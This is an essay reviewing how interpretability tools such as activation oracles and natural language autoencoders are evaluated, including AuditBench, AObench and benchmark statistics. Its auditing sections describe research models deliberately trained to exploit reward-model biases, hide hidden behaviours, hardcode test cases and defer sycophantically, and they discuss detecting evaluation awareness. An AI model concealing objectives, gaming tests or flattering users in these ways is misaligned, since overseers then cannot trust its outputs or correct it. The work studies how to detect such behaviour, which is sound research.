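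The rankings were mostly the same across the three scenarios and several wordings of the cases. But all the models have 2 billion parameters, the rules use at most four clearly labelled fields, and the same two language models interpret every tool's output. A larger model might make a decision from features that no single word in the input represents, and summing gradients by field would then be less useful. Zhong and colleagues argue that a tool that fails in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This is a reasonable warning about the versions they tested, but a tool designed to find broad concepts could be more useful when an auditor does not know which fields to consider.

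### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

An auditor of a real model would not usually know that it follows a yes-or-no rule. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a more realistic test, in which the auditor talks to a model freely and has to find out what is wrong with it. The target does whatever it predicts reward models (systems that score a language model's answers during training) will score highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams investigated the target without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data.

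Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this game to test their natural language autoencoders. Their target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to discover that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases, not just list its odd behaviours.

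According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time when it had the descriptions but not the training data. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the reply and found in them a reference to known reward-model biases.

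The auditors with and without the tool did not have a fixed, equal budget, because each run ended when the auditor submitted its report. Each description also runs to about 500 tokens, so an auditor with the tool received a lot of extra text. Testing whether the content of the descriptions made the difference would require giving the auditor without the tool a similar amount of extra questioning.

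The scoring may also have favoured the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rubric because it gave too little credit for evidence from internals. A report could now succeed by showing internals in which the model labelled its behaviour as a reward-model bias, by naming the Oxford study, or by finding training data about the biases. An auditor with neither internals nor training data had fewer ways to succeed, and had to extract the knowledge from a model trained to hide it. The change makes sense for grading an audit, but it widens the gap between the two sides.

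The tool itself may have worked partly by elicitation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so its weights contained knowledge of the invented study, although the data used to train it as a verbalizer did not mention the study. Learning to write descriptions may have led the copy to output information that the target concealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their training elicited the target's latent knowledge. The activations probably mattered too, since descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Giving the verbalizer activations from an unrelated model would show how much of this information it outputs without the target's activations.

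When the auditor could search only the part of the training data that included the invented documents, it often found them almost at once by searching for "reward model", so the descriptions didn't help. They did help when the auditor could search all the training data, because it mostly looked in the wrong part.

Researchers could also use questioning to find out whether a model has recognised a test. Anthropic reports that the descriptions showed signs of this recognition on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that researchers could instead ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but they prefer the descriptions because the question might prompt the model to draw a conclusion it had not already drawn, and because the model might lie. Asking the model about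 the same transcripts would show whether the descriptions detect cases that questioning misses.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a wider range of targets. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of the models not to admit to their behaviour.

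The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. Although the models rarely confessed, some behaviours, such as flattery, were easy to find this way because they showed up in ordinary replies.

The best results came from black-box tools in which another language model writes a varied batch of prompts. One tool has the target continue raw text without the usual chat format, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another has the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%. A third supplies the opening words of the target's reply and reached 51.6%. Tools that used the target's internals could help with some targets but were less effective.

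This comparison favoured the black-box tools. The 25,000-token limit applied only to what the investigator wrote, and one call to a black-box tool could return replies to 100 prompts chosen to follow up a suspicion. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools always covered the same 50 general prompts, and the investigator could not apply them to its own prompts. Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting black-box queries, because this makes it hard to isolate what the model's internals contribute.

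The number and variety of prompts mattered. When the investigator had to write its own opening words, user turns or raw text, its success rate was 34.5–35.0%, no better than with ordinary conversation. The batch versions gave it the same kind of access to the target but raised its success rate by at least 16 points. The investigator often did not use the simpler tools; for example, it never called raw-text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

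The comparison between internals and ordinary conversation has the opposite bias, because an investigator with an activation oracle also gets information from 50 extra prompts. A fairer control would include the target's ordinary replies to those prompts.

In one example from Sheshadri and colleagues, access to internals helped a great deal but was not necessary. Some targets were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. For a version trained on documents, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. It also found it in 15 runs with each of two tools that don't use internals, the raw-text tool and the opening-words tool. For another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the white-box tools helped. Having the target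 write user messages revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic.

The results also depended on how the researchers trained the targets. Among targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets with the stronger training, the tools did worse on average than ordinary conversation. A benchmark with only the easier targets would have made these tools look much better.

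A tool can score low even if its output contains the answer. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Some tools also misled the investigator. When the researchers added a vector meant to make the targets more honest, the targets often confessed to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%.

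Guessing could also account for some of the successes. The investigator has ten guesses, and several of the 14 behaviours are well-known faults of language models. An agent that always guessed flattery, deference to users and self-promotion would identify 3 of the 14 behaviours (21%) without questioning the target. The average success rate on the hardest group of targets was 22.2%.

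## Holding the text fixed while the model's state changes

Researchers need to specially train taboo models and models with hidden motives before testing a verbalizer on them. They can also use an ordinary model, and give the verbalizer activations from the same few tokens in two different contexts. Suppose a model writes "Wait," once after an arithmetic slip and once after misreading a question. The activations at "Wait," differ because they depend on everything the model processed before that word. A verbalizer that recovers only the word has to give the same answer both times, but one that reads the model's state should report a different reason for writing it each time.

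### What identical tokens control for

Each pair in the test places the same tokens *s* after two different contexts *c*, and a target with fixed weights computes the activations *h* = *f*(*c*, *s*). If the right answer differs between the two contexts, a reader that sees only *s* gets at most one answer in each pair right, so it scores at most 50% on the whole test, however much it knows about the world. Goyal and colleagues used paired images to put the same limit on systems that saw only the question.

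However, the activations differ only because the earlier text differs, so a verbalizer could pass by recovering that text and answering from it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, in *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, warn about tasks that hide the start of a chain of thought. Later activations carry a lot of information about the hidden part, which gives probes an unfair advantage over a monitor that reads only the visible text. A pass on a same-token test therefore rules out text inversion of the shared tokens as the explanation, but not text inversion of the context. A failure shows that the verbalizer could not reconstruct the context, since doing so would have let it pass.

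Researchers can hold all the text fixed and change the model's weights, as when several Taboo models receive the same prompt. They can also steer the model by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. If the verbalizer's answer then changes, the text cannot be the reason.

### The same words from a confused model

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tried the public activation oracles on an ordinary reasoning model, Qwen3-32B. They suspected text inversion from the start, because Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracles largely to predict the words before or after an activation.

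In one test, Jakkli and colleagues used 25 pairs of puzzles, each with a complete and an incomplete version. The complete version might give a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete one only its floor area. From the model's reasoning, they picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", which occur with either version and do not reveal which one it is. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. In another condition, the model worked on the incomplete puzzle, but at the chosen point they inserted the exact words it had written for the complete one.

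| Puzzle | Words at the chosen point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete puzzle | 57% |

When the words were the same, the oracle gave the same classification for the complete and the incomplete puzzle in 53 of 54 cases. It reported missing information more often only when the model had written its own words about the incomplete puzzle, which suggests that the oracle was responding to the wording. It also reported missing information in 59% of cases where nothing was missing. It never correctly named the missing information, although the post's summary lists one success in 54.

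The test does not establish that the activations at those words held the information. A model may not represent its confusion while it processes "No, because it's a", particularly when the words come from another run. A probe that distinguished the two sets of activations would have settled this. Without one, the result shows only that the oracle did not respond to the change of context, possibly because the activations contained little for it to respond to.

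### Editing the mistake

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack (question or abandon its line of reasoning). They collected 2,300 such points from arithmetic problems where the preceding text did not make the reason obvious, and gave the oracle activations from a handful of tokens around each point. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific. About 100 of these remained after excluding cases that a language model could also answer from the preceding text. Because this filter removes the language model's successes, the remaining cases can't be used to compare it fairly with the oracle.

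They then took cases that the oracle had answered correctly and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model backtracked for a different reason, keeping the tokens at the backtracking point the same. In one example, the model originally checked that 17 × 23 = 391 using the identity (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *a*² − *b*², and the oracle's answer was that the model was exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer was that the model was unsure about the result beyond that digit.

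The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases. It kept its old answer in 5 and gave a wrong new one in 2. In all 8 successes, it repeated a keyword from the text just before the turn. In the example, the model had just written that its check covered only the units digit.

The oracle did use the activations, since its answer changed while the tokens stayed the same. But it used them to recover the nearby text, which was already available to anyone reading the input. Jakkli and colleagues acknowledge that repeating a nearby word may be the easiest way to explain a backtrack, and an oracle that read the model's state well might do it too. A stricter test would change a mistake much earlier in the text and leave the last few sentences alone. That would be hard to arrange, because many of their edits made the model stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason.

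Same-token tests also expose vague answers. In a sample of 77 probes on 33 pieces of reasoning, a language model classified 49.4% of the oracle's answers as generic. An answer such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of most maths problems, so someone who grades one answer at a time may accept it. If the oracle gives that answer in two contexts where the model is uncertain about different things, it has not identified what the model is uncertain about in either context.

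### Predicting numbers and detecting deference

The oracle did even worse at predicting numbers. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems, did not let it write out its reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict the number Qwen would give. They gave the oracle activations from the whole prompt in some tests and from only the formatting tokens just before the reply in others. The oracle kept answering "10" or "12", even for 1 + 1 and for problems whose answers were −8369 and 138.

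Qwen may not have worked out the answers to the long expressions before it began to write, in which case the oracle had no answer to read. That can't explain the result for 1 + 1. Jakkli and colleagues also caution that the right number might have ranked high, but not first, among the oracle's possible answers, which they did not test rigorously.

Their test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, used moral dilemmas from Reddit. They found about 200 dilemmas on which Qwen reliably changed its verdict when the user hinted at a preference, and built a test from ten prompts with the hint and ten without. In its reasoning, Qwen justified the new verdict without mentioning the user. Given activations from Qwen's whole turn, the oracle told the two groups apart with an AUROC of 0.60, though the post's summary gives about 0.55. If each prompt contributed one reply,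 random guessing would score 0.60 or higher in about a quarter of such tests.

A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but Jakkli and colleagues scored it on its training examples and warn that it may have memorised them. Its score is therefore poor evidence that the activations held a signal the oracle missed.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026), the conference version of the work, describes the missing-information, number and sycophancy tests as tasks where text inversion cannot help. Recovering only the few tokens next to the probe would not help, but recovering the whole input could. A verbalizer that recovered the full puzzle could notice the missing dimension, and one that recovered "1 + 1" could add. In the sycophancy test, Qwen consistently chose one verdict with the hint and the other without it, so a reader who could see which verdict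 the reasoning favoured could sort the replies by whether the hint was present. GPT-5.2 matched the best probes in this way on the similar test by Ivanova and colleagues. Because good text inversion would have helped, the oracle's failures are more serious than the description implies, and success would have been weak evidence that it had read anything beyond the text.

### Running the oracle without activations

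A verbalizer may also answer from its own knowledge. The simplest check is a no-activation ablation, which asks the same verbalizer the same question without the activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about subjects that China censors. Qwen models have learned facts about these subjects but often lie or refuse to discuss them. The oracle had to detect that the model was withholding something. For comparison, an ordinary copy of Qwen read the conversation and answered the same questions.

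| Subject | Oracle with activations | Oracle without activations | Ordinary Qwen reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Detention of Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Total | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

Nine answers per column are far too few to show that removing the activations helps. But the oracle succeeded at least as often without the activations, so its successes with them are no evidence that it had read them. It started as a copy of Qwen, so it already knows about these events. Jakkli and colleagues suspect that training it to answer questions about hidden information also loosened its inherited censorship. A question can also give away the subject, such as "Is the model hiding information about organ harvesting?"

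The ablation cannot show that the oracle did not use the activations when it had them. The oracle might read the answer from the activations when they are present and fall back on its own knowledge when they are not. Removing the activations also gives the oracle an input unlike those it was trained on, so it may behave oddly. Inserting activations from an unrelated prompt avoids this second problem by keeping the input in its usual form.

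### Steering and other successes

The best positive result came from steering. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for the pirate concept to Qwen's activations at various strengths while it answered a question about its day. At a strength of 0.15, the reply was nearly identical to the normal one, and a language model that compared the two texts found no difference, but the oracle described the model as thinking about "the mysteries of the sea" and as unusually mischievous. Pirate talk appeared in the reply only at higher strengths, and by 0.5 the whole text was in that style.

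The experimenters had added the pirate vector from outside, so the oracle could not have learned about it by recovering the text. The oracle was also unlikely to mention the sea from its own knowledge when asked whether a model was behaving strangely. This is a clear case of an oracle reporting something about a model's internals that was not in the text, although the evidence is a few quoted answers about one concept.

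Steering is also a fairly easy case, because it repeatedly pushes the activations in the same direction and the oracle only has to identify one persistent shift. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that models with planted secrets may be easy to read for the same reason, since Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves a constant trace. Detecting such a shift is quite different from working out which step of a calculation a model is uncertain about.

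The oracle also did better when Jakkli and colleagues asked it to choose among four descriptions of a backtrack. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the decoded tokens, usually ". Wait". With only 15 questions, the difference is about three answers.

The gap was larger for predicting the preceding tokens in a chain of thought, where the oracle had an F1 of 0.45 and a language model given the same few tokens had about 0.20. For the following tokens, the scores were 0.38 and 0.30. Both results show that the activations contain more information than the tokens at their own positions. But the extra information may just be the surrounding text, which the language model did not receive.

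### The reply on thresholds and context

Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, replied that the near-chance results on tasks such as sycophancy were largely due to how the answers were scored. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" whatever the question. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 20% for every sycophantic reply and 5% for every other reply. It would always answer "No" and be right half the time on a balanced test, even though its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. On one sycophancy task, they found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83.

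This is good advice about scoring, but it does not fully account for the earlier result, which was also an AUROC. A tendency to answer "No" cannot lower an AUROC computed from the oracle's probabilities. It could have lowered the earlier score only if Jakkli and colleagues used the yes-or-no answers alone, because the AUROC is then the average of the two groups' recognition rates. The difference between 0.60 and 0.83 may also reflect different target models or examples, or the small size of the first test.

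The higher score suggests that the oracles can detect sycophancy better than the first test implied, but it does not show that they do so by reading internals. On the related task of Ivanova and colleagues, a detector that used only the model's uncertainty about its answer also reached 0.83.

The point about thresholds applies better to the missing-information test, which counted classifications. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases, but it may have assigned a somewhat higher probability to a gap when the puzzle had one. Torrielli and colleagues found something similar with secret words, which the oracles often ranked highly without writing them. Comparing the probabilities for the complete and incomplete puzzles would show whether this happened.

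Bauer and colleagues also argue that oracles need activations from enough tokens. On their backtracking task, the original oracle needed the last 50 activations to beat a model that read the full text. Jakkli and colleagues used only a few tokens, so their low success rate on backtracking may be partly due to that choice. But a longer window also gives the oracle more text to recover. In the edited-reasoning test, a 50-token window could have included the edited words, in which case the tokens would no longer have been identical. The reply therefore does not undermine that test's main finding.

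To filter out invented answers, Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On the Taboo task, this kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of the kept answers were right, compared with 46.6% without the filter. The filter works there because the oracle's errors vary, so it would not help with an oracle that answers "10" to every sum.

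### Default answers and the wording of the question

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) checked an oracle's default answer directly. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there, but Qwen recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies. For 22 replies, Jo took activations from just before the model stated its choice and asked a public activation oracle what the model was going to say.

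The oracle's success depended heavily on the question's wording. As a check, Jo included activations from the tokens that stated the recommendation, which should make the question easy. For 16 replies that recommended walking, the oracle answered correctly 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" but only twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" Jo concludes that nobody can interpret an oracle's failure without first checking that the same wording works in an easy case. Jakkli and colleagues reported no such check for their questions about numbers.

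Jo then measured the default by inserting activations from unrelated prompts, such as recipes and code. The oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. With activations from just before the model stated its choice about the car wash, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 cases, which this default cannot explain. Copying a nearby word does not explain it well either. In eight cases from various points before the choice, the short span of probed tokens contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk", yet the oracle answered "walk" in five.

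Jo takes this as evidence that the oracle was reading the model's commitment and not the text. But the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, so it could have recovered the question from the activations and given Qwen's usual answer. The oracle answered "walk" for five of the six replies that went on to recommend driving. This fits both explanations, since in Jo's account the model leans towards walking until longer reasoning overrides it. Giving the same text to a copy of the oracle without activations would show whether the activations are needed to explain the result.

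### AObench

Bauer and colleagues collected eleven tests into AObench, a benchmark for activation oracles, and tried to make them robust to text inversion. The tests vary a good deal in how robust they are. The last column describes what a verbalizer could do if it recovered the target's text perfectly but learned nothing else.

| Test | What the oracle has to do | What recovering the text would achieve |
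|---|---|---|
| Activation sensitivity | Answer differently for the same tokens in different contexts | A pass, if it recovers the earlier context |
| Taboo | Name a secret word that fine-tuning planted | Little, unless the text contains hints |
| Missing information | Notice a gap that the target has overlooked | A pass, if it spots the gap itself |
| Sycophancy | Detect deference to the user | Often a pass, from the reasoning |
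| Persona | Answer questions about the system prompt | A pass |
| Exam answers | Predict the target's answer if someone interrupted its reasoning | Often a pass, from the question and the reasoning so far |
| Numbers | Predict the numbers in an arithmetic problem | A pass, if it can also do the sum |
| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to change course | Some success, from signs of doubt |
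| Problem domain | Identify the subject of the problem | A pass |
| Hallucination | Avoid inventing details | A pass |
| Specificity | Describe the reasoning concretely | A pass, by giving details from the text |

Only the Taboo test uses an answer that is stored in the target's weights and normally absent from its text. Only the activation-sensitivity test keeps the tokens the same, and Bauer and colleagues call it particularly promising. The other tests mostly use questions whose answers the nearby text does not state outright. An oracle can't pass these by copying a word, but it can still pass by recovering the text and inferring the answer from it.

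They designed their new training data around the same concern. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The answer had to be hard to infer from the text of the first part but plausibly available from its activations. Replacing the old question-and-answer data with these questions raised the oracle's average chance-adjusted score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 when they also trained on the target's own reasoning, used activations from five layers and injected them more strongly.

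Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial. The specificity score, for instance, rose from 0.076 to 0.205. In the full paper, they credit the extra layers with part of the improvement, but their conference abstract reports that oracles reading several layers brought no substantial gain.

An oracle can raise its average over these eleven tests by getting better at recovering text. The activation-sensitivity score is more relevant to internals, and Bauer and colleagues report a significant improvement on it. But an oracle can pass that test by giving a different answer in each context, even if neither answer is true. When Bauer and colleagues trained an oracle further with rewards for changing its answer between contexts, being specific, and not being obviously wrong, some scores rose and others fell.

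*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether the true description of an activation can be picked out from among rivals. The true description was picked every time when the rivals described other activations, but only 56–64% of the time when they were fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four claims made false. False claims were hard to detect because they barely affected the reconstruction. Switching to a false version increased the angle between the rebuilt and the true activation by 0.06 degrees, while switching to the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. A verbalizer's descriptions can therefore be sensitive enough to identify an activation and still get particular facts about it wrong.

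AObench also needs a baseline that reads the entire context, because same-token tests can still be passed that way. Bauer and colleagues trained a text-only version that roughly tied with the oracle, but that result comes from a single early run. They were more confident about a comparison with linear probes. After further training on the tasks of Ivanova and colleagues, their oracles consistently matched the probes but never significantly beat them.

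## How to build a benchmark that requires internals

The choice of controls depends on the claim that a high score should support. If the claim is that a layer retains part of the input, a model that reads the input sets the highest score one could expect, and methods don't need to beat it. Ivanova and colleagues give the example of counting how often "strawberry" appears in a chain of thought, which a good activation oracle should be able to do even though anyone reading the text can too. If the claim is that a probe can monitor a model with little computation, the fair comparison is a text monitor that uses the same amount. A claim about what the target has learned or computed is harder to support because the method must beat systems without access to the internals. To show that the target uses the information, researchers must change the internals and observe the output.

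Some studies have found that models explain their own activations better than other models can, and have concluded that models have privileged access to themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* attributes this advantage to architecture, because a model already computes in its own vector space, while another model first has to learn a translation. A benchmark for self-knowledge would therefore need to give the other model a good translation before comparing the two.

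### Routes and controls

A benchmark might test the claim that a verbalizer can report facts that the target learned in training and that its input does not contain. The designers list every way to get the right answer without using the internals, then either block each one or measure how often it succeeds.

| Route to the right answer | Control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the input | A capable model answers from everything the target received | A better reader could score higher |
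| Recovering the text from activations | A model answers from reconstructed text, or the test uses the same tokens in different contexts | The method may recover the earlier context |
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | Remove the activations, or insert some from an unrelated prompt | The verbalizer may use its own knowledge only when the activations are no help |
| Guessing | Draw answers at random and allow one attempt | A few lucky hits on a small test |
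| Questioning the target | An auditor with black-box access asks the same number of questions | Better questions might reveal the answer |
| Learning the task from training labels | Train the same probe on random labels and compute its selectivity | A text classifier may learn the real labels equally well |
| Remembering published results | Ask for the answer without providing any data, and use new facts or models | The system may remember more than it admits |

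One experiment can combine several of these controls. The designers could train ten target models that differ only in the favourite food they are taught for the invented person Tavel Rinn, and run all ten on the same sentence. Each target should also learn facts about many other people, as in PersonaQA, so that a constant trace of fine-tuning does not reveal the food. An auditor would then question each target without seeing its internals, to check whether the food is privileged information.

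A low score is informative only if a high one was possible. Ivanova and colleagues include this among their criteria for a good task, along with reliable labels, difficulty for existing methods and the absence of shortcuts. In one of their tasks, methods must recognise reasoning that leads to an unusual answer, and most scored close to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the signal may be subtle, or that the model's internal state may not differ at all between this reasoning and the ordinary kind. With planted facts, designers can check whether a high score is possible by asking the target directly whether it learned them and training a probe to tell the targets' activations apart.

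Labels based on a single run may also be unreliable. Ivanova and colleagues imagine asking a model for a random number from 1 to 100 and using a method to predict, partway through the reasoning, whether the number will be 50 or less. The model may be more likely to produce a low number at that point and still produce 86. Running it many times from the same point shows how likely a low number is, which is what the method could detect.

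### Fixing the baselines' budgets

A baseline with fewer resources than the method makes the method look better than it is. Both should get the same stretch of text (the baseline as words, the method as activations), the same number of attempts and labelled examples, and the same limit on answer length. If the method's user may question the target, the baseline's user should be allowed to ask as many questions.

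Tuning is also a resource. Ivanova and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each probe, but only several versions of the GPT-5.2 prompt. They chose the probes' settings and thresholds on separate validation items and froze them before the final test, so the search could not directly inflate the test scores, but it still gave the probes more chances to find a good configuration.

Tuning a method on the test items can raise its score a lot without improving the method. The test set for predicting the end of a chain of thought has 58 items. On a test of that size, the score of a method that is right 60% of the time has a standard deviation of about 6 points. If someone tries 20 prompts that are each right 60% of the time, with scores that vary independently, and publishes the best result, the published score will average about 72%. In *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability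 methods*, a blog post about the benchmark of planted decision rules, one of the benchmark's creators warns that it is very easy to get stuck in "interpretability illusions". The team tried at least five variants of its autoencoder methods and worked hard on the format of the circuit tracer's output. Neither tool beat the black-box methods, and this negative result is more convincing because the extra tuning favoured the tools.

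### Gain and chance-adjusted scores

If *s* is the method's score and *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ are the scores of the baselines on the same items, then

gain = *s* − max(*b*₁, …, *b*ₙ).

Comparing against the strongest input-only baseline prevents researchers from claiming a gain over a weak baseline when a better one was available. They should choose the baseline using items that are not in the final test, since the highest of several scores on a small test is partly luck.

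Many benchmarks combine questions with different numbers of possible answers. To put them on a common scale, researchers can use the chance-adjusted score,

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the score from guessing. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect method scores 1. An accuracy of 70% becomes 0.40 for two equally common answers and 0.67 for ten. Bauer and colleagues report their AObench results in chance-adjusted form. The value of *c* should come from the best fixed answer, not simply from the number of options, because some answers may be more common than others.

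Adjusting for chance removes the contribution of guessing but not of reading the input. If a method and a text reader both score 85% on balanced yes-or-no questions, each has a chance-adjusted score of 0.70, but the method's gain over the text reader is zero. Researchers should publish this gain alongside the adjusted score.

### Testing whether a lead is luck

The method and the baseline answer the same items, so a paired test is appropriate. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the items that exactly one of the two systems gets right. Here is an invented result on 200 items.

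| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Method right | 110 | 30 |
| Method wrong | 22 | 38 |

The method is right on 140 items (70%) and the baseline on 132 (66%), a lead of 4 points. They differ on 52 items. If the two systems were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin flip. The test statistic is

(30 − 22)² / (30 + 22) = 64 / 52 ≈ 1.23.

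The test statistic would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. An exact calculation gives a *p*-value of about 0.33, so two equally good systems that differed on 52 items would be at least this far apart about a third of the time. The result does not show that the systems are equal either, because the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about −3 to +11 points, so a useful advantage remains possible. With the same proportions on 700 items, the lead would be significant.

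The *p*-value depends on the number of disagreements as well as the lead. If only the method were right on nine items and only the baseline were right on one, the lead would still be 4 points, but the *p*-value would be about 0.02.

Making many comparisons raises the risk of a false positive, so Li and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, each would need a *p*-value below about 0.008. When the invented people's attributes fitted their names, Patchscopes identified the favourite sport 40% of the time and the text-only model 22%. Even this difference was not significant.

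McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items are ten samples of reasoning on each of 20 questions, the method may succeed on all ten samples for a question for the same reason. Researchers should then calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual samples.

### The trap in keeping only hard items

Designers may try to make a benchmark require internals by keeping only the items that a text reader gets wrong. This can make any other system look better than the text reader, even one that uses no internals.

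Suppose two text readers are each right on 60% of 200 items. The designers keep the 80 items that the first reader failed, so it scores 0% on the new benchmark. If the two readers' errors are independent, the second is still right on 60% of the kept items, or 48 of them. If someone presented the second reader as an interpretability method, it would show a gain of 60 points over the first. The first reader might also score above 0% on another run if its answers vary between runs.

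Filtering with several different readers helps in practice because real readers tend to fail on the same difficult items. It would not help if their errors were independent. Three readers who are each right on 60% of items would then leave only 0.4³, or 6.4%, of the items, and a fourth would still be right on 60% of those. Sampling each reader several times also helps, because the designers can then drop items that a reader missed only by chance.

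To find out how well the kept items can still be solved from the input alone, the designers need to run an input-only baseline that was not used to choose them. The method's gain over this baseline is more meaningful than its gain over the readers used in the filter. The designers should also publish results on the unfiltered set, where no reader has a built-in disadvantage.

Filtering also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 items have the wrong label, and a good reader answers 95% of the other 980 correctly. It fails the remaining 49. If it gives the true answers to the 20 mislabelled items, it fails those too, and the filtered benchmark has 69 items, 29% of them mislabelled.

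Ivanova and colleagues faced a related risk when they prioritised tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor fell short. They selected whole tasks rather than individual items, but a probe could still have looked good simply because its weaknesses differed from GPT-5.2's. Their word-frequency classifier guarded against this because it used the same text as GPT-5.2. Bauer and colleagues had a language model write questions meant to be hard to answer from the text, and they likewise recommend checking explicitly that an evaluation is hard for a black-box monitor.

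A benchmark can pass these checks and become uninformative later. According to *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, current language models have saturated existing monitoring benchmarks by reading the chain of thought. Designers can rerun the text baselines with each new generation of models and publish the date of each run with the scores. Randomly chosen planted facts stay informative longer, but once they are online, a later verbalizer may have been trained on them. Each new evaluation should therefore use new ones.

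### Scoring by intervention

Researchers can test a method's account of the model by changing the model, instead of comparing answers with those of a text reader. They alter the components or activation directions that the method identifies as responsible for a behaviour, then check whether the output changes as the account predicts. Describing the input well is not enough to pass this test, because the method has to locate something in the network.

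The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses interventions on four language models with between 117 million and 8 billion parameters. One of its tasks, indirect object identification (IOI), has sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Each input comes with a counterfactual, an altered input whose activations experimenters use as replacements.

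In the circuit localization track, a method has to find a circuit, meaning a small set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. The experimenters replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the counterfactual input and measure how strongly the model still prefers the original answer. If *m* is the strength of this preference, the faithfulness of circuit *C* in network *N* is

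*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m*(∅) is the preference when the experimenters have replaced everything. Suppose the full network prefers "Mary" by 4 units, and by −4 after they replace everything. A circuit that preserves a preference of 2 has a faithfulness of (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. A value above 1 is possible because a circuit can leave out components that work against the answer.

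MIB calculates faithfulness for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network, and combines the results into two measures. The first is the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards circuits that help the model do the task. The second is the area between the curve and 1, where 0 is a perfect score. It rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its weaknesses.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB. On the second measure, where lower is better, random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models. The best method scored 0.11 or lower on ten of eleven task-model combinations and 0.18 on the other, a set of difficult science questions. Combining several attribution methods worked well, as did removing connections whose effect changed sign between samples. But no method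 was best on every combination. One of the strongest methods scored 0.45 on multiple-choice questions with Llama, while simple attribution patching scored 0.09.

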